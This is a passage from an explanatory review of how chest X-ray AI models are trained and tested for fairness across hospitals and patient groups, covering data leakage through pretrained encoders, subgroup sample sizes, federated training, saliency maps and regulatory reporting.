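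*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that DANN works by removing information about the patient's group. In its CheXpert tests, a classifier could predict sex from DANN's features with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after ordinary training. DANN also didn't reduce the equalized-odds gap in those tests. The evidence from Yang and colleagues supports preferring models that reveal less about the patient's group, but it doesn't support removing that information regardless of what else gets worse.

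### Newer methods on a second dataset

In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create training X-rays. The generator can produce new images for a chosen disease and patient group, or edit a real X-ray so that only the disease or only the group should change. They trained a diagnostic model on real images from CheXpert Plus and an equal number of artificial ones, then tested it on 8,347 PA images from MIMIC-CXR.

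Compared with adding artificial images chosen only by disease, CIPHER reduced the largest AUROC gap between age groups on MIMIC-CXR by 0.038 (35.8%) and the racial gap by 0.028 (43.7%), while mean AUROC rose by 0.001. These reductions were larger than those on CheXpert Plus.

The percentages imply that the racial gap fell from about 0.064 to 0.036, but this drop may be due to chance. In the study of 117 models by Lotfinia and colleagues, chance alone would have produced a median racial gap of 0.046 in MIMIC-CXR. The test sets differ, but a gap between the best and worst of four groups can easily change this much by chance.

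In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), Mottez, Fay and colleagues kept the features of a network trained on CheXpert and replaced its final layer with a classifier made of many small decision trees. They also repeatedly added to the training set the images the model was least sure about. They report smaller gaps by sex, age and race on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

But they measured gaps in AUPRC, which depends on prevalence. In their CheXpert data, 18.3% of images from Black patients show cardiomegaly, compared with 11.5% from White patients. A model that ranked both groups' images equally well would still have an AUPRC gap.

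Results for the same method can also conflict. *FairREAD* (2024) removes demographic information from the image features, adds the patient's recorded details back in, and uses a separate threshold for each group. Its developers trained it on CheXpert and report better accuracy and fairness than competing methods on MIMIC-CXR. But when Sun and colleagues tested it on CheXpert, its equalized-odds gap was 19.4 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for ordinary training and 10.9 for their own method. They compared eight combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, so the choice of groups may explain part of the disagreement.

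*SWiFT* (2025) tests a pneumothorax model from MIMIC-CXR on both CheXpert and NIH, but uses only images labeled with pneumothorax or "No Finding". This leaves out patients with other diseases, whom a real hospital would also see.

In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained an image-and-text model on MIMIC-CXR while hiding race or sex. They then trained a final classifier on 10% of the labeled CheXpert Plus training data and tested it on 450 CheXpert Plus images. The racial gap in equalized odds was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 11.7 without the correction, but the model had already learned from the test hospital's labels.

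There seems to be no published count of how many new methods are tested on only one dataset. Eight methods from December 2024 to October 2026 give a rough picture, though they aren't a representative sample:

| Test of fairness | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Trained at one hospital, tested at another | CIPHER, Mottez and colleagues, *FairREAD*, *SWiFT* |
| Tested at a second hospital after further training there | AdFair-CLIP |
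| Results on two datasets, transfer between them unclear | *Stride-Net* (2026) |
| One dataset only | Sun and colleagues, *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) |

If researchers train a new model on each of two datasets, good results on both don't show that fairness transfers. To show that, they have to test a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Among the four main datasets, they can only do this for race between Boston and Stanford, because NIH and PadChest don't release patients' race.

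## How should a model built on these datasets be trained and tested?

A sound test uses patients and hospitals that were not in the training data. Researchers should set the model's thresholds before they see the test results, and report results separately for each hospital and age group.

| Step | Reason | Sign that someone skipped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tabulate patients, views and prevalence by dataset | Any of these can change a model's results | The paper gives only each dataset's name and size |
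| 2. Map the labels and drop those that don't match | One word can stand for different findings | Results for a finding that a dataset never labeled |
| 3. Split by patient | X-rays of the same person look alike | Counts of images in each split, but not of patients |
| 4. Hold out whole datasets | A model can learn one hospital's habits | "External" images from a training hospital |
| 5. Fix thresholds before the test and report them | Thresholds transfer worse than rankings | Only an AUROC, or a sensitivity with no threshold |
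| 6. Report each hospital and age band, with intervals that resample patients | An average can hide a failure | One pooled score with a very narrow interval |

### Preparing the data

The first table should describe the images left after all exclusions, since keeping only PA views or only patients of known race changes who is in the sample. Copying a description from an earlier paper risks repeating its errors. For example, *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lists MIMIC-CXR as an intensive-care cohort of 188,546 people, but the dataset has about 65,000 patients, selected through the emergency department.

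Cohen and colleagues mapped the labels by reading each dataset's label descriptions by hand, found 18 labels in common and published the mapping as code. When a dataset lacked a label, they left that label out of the training loss for the dataset's images. The NIH dataset has no fracture label, for example, and counting fractures as absent would have rewarded the model for recognising NIH images and predicting no fracture.

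Chapagai and colleagues matched 12 findings across NIH, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. They merged NIH's mass and nodule labels to fit CheXpert's "lung lesion", and they did not score a finding separately at a hospital with fewer than ten positive images of it. VinDr-CXR's test set had three images with emphysema and none with edema, so neither finding was scored separately on that dataset. When a label's meaning varies between datasets, as with pneumonia, it is worth having radiologists read a sample from each dataset using the same rules.

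Splitting by image instead of by patient almost guarantees that some patients will have images in both the training and test sets. If 80% of images are randomly assigned to the training set and one of a patient's five images is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The model can then use that patient's pacemaker or old scars to predict the label.

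Searching for copied images isn't enough to rule out patients appearing in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) looked for near-identical images in the official splits of three public datasets. In two brain MRI datasets, 29% and 66% of the test images had a near copy in the training set, while the chest X-ray dataset had none. But such a search would miss two X-rays of one person taken a year apart. Ruling out the overlap requires patient identifiers, which VinDr-CXR doesn't release.

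### External tests that aren't external

A held-out dataset is a valid test only if its images are new to the model. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* reports that one public brain MRI collection includes most of another, so a researcher who trains on the first and tests on the second reuses about four in five training images for testing. Chest X-ray datasets also overlap. The pneumonia dataset of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) consists of NIH images with new labels, and CheXpert Plus contains CheXpert images.

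Pretrained encoders make the overlap harder to notice, because someone else chose their training data. Microsoft's RAD-DINO, the encoder that Pérez-García and colleagues built, learned from X-rays without labels. Its pretraining data included NIH, CheXpert, PadChest and the official training part of MIMIC-CXR, and Microsoft published a list of the images. In their 2026 comparison of patient groups, Lotfinia and colleagues checked that list against their own test images:

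| Source of test images | Test images | On RAD-DINO's pretraining list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | 44,636 | 40,828 (91%) |
| CheXpert | 29,318 | 29,318 (100%) |
| NIH | 25,596 | 25,596 (100%) |
| PadChest | 22,045 | 18,883 (86%) |
| VinDr-CXR and a Vietnamese dataset of children | 4,397 | 0 |
| All | 125,992 | 114,625 (91%) |

Lotfinia and colleagues split their data by patient, but that only separates the images used to fit the final classifier from those used to test it. They also made their own split of MIMIC-CXR. The official test set would probably have avoided the overlap in that dataset, since Microsoft pretrained RAD-DINO only on the official training set. The conclusions about race held when Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their main analysis without RAD-DINO and another encoder with the same problem.

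The effect of overlap on accuracy probably depends on whether the encoder was trained on the labels as well as the images. The DenseNet-121 in TorchXRayVision, a free software library, was trained on both. Tetteh and colleagues used it as a baseline and noted that its training data overlapped their test data. Its mean AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for their best models, which were trained without images from the test hospital. A reader who missed the note would mistake 0.88 for an external result.

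The evidence is mixed for encoders that learned from images alone. Pérez-García and colleagues call the RSNA dataset external, although its images come from the NIH dataset and they pretrained their encoder, RAD-DINO, on all 112,120 NIH images. This overlap gave RAD-DINO no obvious advantage. Its AUPRC on RSNA was 0.710, compared with 0.714 for MRM, an encoder pretrained only on MIMIC-CXR. On pneumothorax images from a dataset that neither encoder had used, RAD-DINO scored 0.801 and MRM scored 0.749.

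Unlabeled images from the test hospital can improve a model's accuracy there. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on microscope slides of lung cancer. Adapting an encoder with unlabeled slides from the target hospital raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, for two classes) from 78.8% to 84.9%. For hospitals that contributed no slides, it rose less, from 81.6% to 83.8%.

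Developers often don't publish a list like Microsoft's. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that the public description of Google's MedGemma names MIMIC-CXR as pretraining data. VinDr-CXR isn't always a safe test set either, because *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) identifies it as a pretraining source for the model CheXficient. The same paper warns that a lack of documentation isn't evidence of independence.

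Software designed to detect overlap between training and test data gives many false alarms, according to *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), so a positive result isn't proof of overlap. It is safer to test on a hospital's own unpublished images or on a dataset released after the model, such as TAIX-Ray, which came out after the 18 models compared in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*.

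### Setting thresholds and reporting groups

To reach a sensitivity of 80%, Lotfinia and colleagues set each threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of positive validation images and did not change it afterward. If only the prevalence differs at a new hospital, the hospital can use the odds correction to adjust the threshold without new labels. Otherwise, it needs a labeled sample of its own patients to choose the threshold, and different patients to check it.

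An overall sensitivity can hide a very poor result in a small group. The worst case is that every missed case falls in one group. If that group supplies a share *x* of all cases, its sensitivity can be as low as:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / *x*

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) calculates how low a chest X-ray product's sensitivity could be for particular groups, given its average of 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients in the product's studies, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. Only 1% of NIH's images are of people aged 80 or over, so an overall score on NIH provides almost no evidence of how well a model performs for them.

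Measuring a group's sensitivity takes many positive cases. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs 139 cases per group to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. Dividing 139 by the prevalence gives the number of patients required:

| Finding | At the prevalence in | Patients needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effusion | CheXpert (40.0%) | about 350 |
| Effusion | PadChest (7.8%) | about 1,800 |
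| Pneumothorax | CheXpert (8.7%) | about 1,600 |
| Pneumothorax | PadChest (0.4%) | about 35,000 |

A comparison of men and women for pneumothorax would therefore need about 70,000 patients at PadChest's prevalence, and PadChest has about 67,000 in total.

To calculate an interval, a researcher randomly draws as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement, keeps all the images of each patient drawn, and recomputes the score. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores from 1,000 repeats. Resampling images instead of patients can make gaps due to chance look real, as the experiment with shuffled race showed.

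It also helps to report the smallest gap that the test could have detected. For the median model on MIMIC-CXR, a racial gap in AUROC had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before Lotfinia and colleagues corrected for the number of models. Dividing patients into smaller groups makes gaps even harder to detect. When the researchers compared racial groups within each hospital, view and age band, only about a quarter of the resamples had enough images in every group to be usable.

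### Pooled, balanced and federated training

The simplest way to use several datasets is to pool them. Cohen and colleagues found that a model trained on all the datasets beat almost every model trained on one, except for pneumonia on NIH. They don't count this as better generalisation, because the pooled data included images from each test hospital. To measure generalisation, they left the test hospital's dataset out of training. Zech and colleagues showed that when disease prevalence differs between hospitals, a model trained on pooled data can also learn to recognise the hospital and use it to predict disease.

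Balanced sampling takes equal numbers of images from each dataset at every step, instead of drawing at random from the merged data. The gains that Tetteh and colleagues reported varied with the datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean AUROC, random | Mean AUROC, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH and CheXpert | PadChest | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| NIH and PadChest | CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.74 | 0.79 |
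| NIH and MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CheXpert and PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR and PadChest | NIH | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Balanced sampling won in five of the six settings and tied in the other, though the paper reports that it won in all six. The size of the gains is also puzzling. Each dataset supplied 27,520 training images under both methods, so a random batch of 64 would already hold about 32 from each. The balanced method adds up the losses from two batches before each update, so it may simply have used more images per step. The table also lists only one random seed per setting. Balanced sampling takes little effort and is worth trying, but someone should repeat this experiment before anyone counts on a gain of 0.04.

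In federated training, hospitals build a model together without sharing images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the changes to the model. A central server combines the changes and returns the new version for another round. In their 2025 study, Lotfinia and colleagues compared this with training at each hospital alone. The pneumonia counts below are estimates from the rounded prevalences they report:

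| Dataset | Training images | With pneumonia | Pneumonia AUROC, alone | Pneumonia AUROC, federated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | about 600 | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| NIH | 86,524 | about 900 | 0.683 | 0.717 |
| Vietnamese children | 7,728 | about 900 | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| CheXpert | 128,356 | about 2,600 | 0.750 | 0.716 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | about 4,400 | 0.845 | 0.839 |

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that federated training helps smaller adult datasets and can harm larger ones. The number of pneumonia cases fits the results better than the number of images. NIH and PadChest have almost the same number of images, but NIH, which has far fewer pneumonia cases, gained while PadChest lost slightly. With five datasets, this pattern is only suggestive, and CheXpert's loss could also come from its different rules for labeling pneumonia. For "No Finding", federated training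 made almost no difference on CheXpert or PadChest.

Starting the federated model from DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, raised its average AUROC on CheXpert from 0.793 to 0.803, close to the 0.810 of local training. The federated model then beat local training on PadChest and the children's dataset. But the local models didn't start from DINOv2, so part of this advantage may come from the pretraining rather than from federated training. All the test patients came from the participating hospitals, so the study doesn't show how well the federated model would perform elsewhere.

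### Should a hospital train on its own data?

Cohen and colleagues advise against tuning a model to the hospital that will use it, because they think the model would mostly learn local labeling habits, which may not match what the images show. They would rather name the source dataset in each prediction, such as "NIH pneumonia", and show doctors the outputs of several models.

Haoran Zhang of MIT, who co-led the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, gave nearly the opposite advice in Inside Precision Medicine, recommending that hospitals test any outside model on their own data and train on their own data whenever they have enough.

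Neither group tested its advice directly. Cohen and colleagues compared models trained with and without the test hospital's data, but scored them mostly against that hospital's own labels. Zhang's reason was that fairness often fails to transfer, which supports local testing more strongly than local training.

An experiment could settle the matter for a given hospital. It would tune an outside model on the hospital's report labels, then score both versions on the same new patients, once against report labels and once against labels from independent experts. The AUROCs here are invented:

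| | Report labels | Expert labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| After tuning, if it learned labeling habits | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| After tuning, if it learned about local patients | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Without the expert labels, the two outcomes look identical. For pneumonia, CT scans or the patient's later course would be a better reference standard than a second reading of the same X-ray.

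The loss on CheXpert was much smaller when radiologists supplied the labels, which gives some support to Cohen and colleagues' warning. But real differences in patients, such as age and severity, support Zhang's. Until someone runs the experiment, a hospital has good reason to test an outside model and set its thresholds locally. It should retrain the model only if retraining also improves performance when measured against expert labels.

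### Testing on edited images

A hospital may want to know how a model will perform on images from a new scanner before enough of them have been labeled. Developers often test this by changing an image's brightness, contrast or sharpness. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an image generator trained on PadChest. The generator encodes a patient's X-ray, changes the recorded scanner or sex, and produces a new image that should keep the rest of the patient's anatomy.

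Researchers trained pneumonia models on images from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC. They compared the change in average precision (a measure similar to AUPRC) on edited images with the change on real images from the other make, matched for age and pneumonia. Average precision fell on real Philips images and rose on real IDC images. The changes on the edited images were in the same directions and had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple edits.

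That correlation overstates how useful the method is for choosing a model. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.49. The experiment had nine models for each direction, giving 153 pairs of models, of which 81 had one model from each direction. Ranking the models only by whether their direction was harmful, and at random within each direction, would give an average tau of 81/153, or 0.53. The edited images therefore predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but apparently not which model would handle it best. For changes of sex, tau was 0.70, so the method may rank models better there.

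The real test images also came from the same hospital in Alicante, with the same labeling rules, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can predict the effect of a move to Boston, where the labels change too. The generator had trained on images from both makes of scanner and both sexes, so a hospital would still need images from its new scanner, though not pneumonia labels for them.

### Can saliency maps reveal errors?

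A saliency map is a heatmap showing which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction. Developers often show one beside each prediction so that a doctor can notice if the model relied on the wrong area. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these maps reveal a model's errors at a new hospital. They used their two NIH-trained models and 303,768 decisions per model, each about one finding in one image.

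For each decision, they divided the share of the heatmap that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. A value of 1 means that the map is no more concentrated on the chest than chance. They then asked how well this value separated correct positive calls from false ones, and compared it with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. These are the AUROCs for the DenseNet-121:

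| Telling correct positive calls from false ones | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration of the map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Model's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps were useless for detecting errors on NIH and CheXpert and somewhat informative on VinDr-CXR. An error detector tuned on NIH that combined the maps with confidence did worse on VinDr-CXR than one without the maps (by 0.023), because it had learned from NIH that more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors, while on VinDr-CXR they went with fewer.

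Confidence itself helps only modestly. On VinDr-CXR, 57% of the DenseNet's positive predictions were wrong. Keeping the more confident half lowered the share of wrong predictions to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50%.

This is strong evidence against one way of using the maps, but not every way. A map centred on a chest drain scores well on this measure even if the model has mistaken the drain for a pneumothorax. A doctor might notice this mistake, but the maps were also often in the wrong place. For 58% of findings on CheXpert images, the peak of the DenseNet's map fell inside the area radiologists outlined, compared with 89% for points marked by other radiologists.

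### What reporting standards and regulators ask

Reporting guidelines recommend many of these steps. CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, recommends that researchers state whether they separated their data by image, patient or institution. TRIPOD+AI, which covers clinical prediction models in general, recommends reporting results with confidence intervals, including for key patient groups. The international STANDING Together recommendations on health data are that dataset creators document who is included and who is missing, and that users check for differences between groups. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended reporting results by patient group in draft guidance in January 2025.

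Walston and colleagues explain that FDA authorisation or a European CE mark indicates that a product works for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Companies also don't have to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products and counted how many reported on patient groups:

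| | Gave the number of patients per group | Also gave results per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, age or race | 392 | 77 |
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

Only 14% of the studies gave both the size of the groups and the results. Chest X-ray studies did better than average, with 24 of 79 giving results for at least one kind of group. Newer studies weren't significantly more likely to do so, but the search ended in November 2024, so the review can't show whether the latest guidelines have helped. Publishing results by group isn't always enough, because some groups may be too small to compare. Of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software, 14 may have had too few patients to compare men and women.

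Regulators' documents have been even less complete. Of 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021, only 4% came with information on study participants' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 products approved in Japan had a standalone performance study with complete information on race or nationality, sex and age. For 16 of them, the documents gave only the number of cases.
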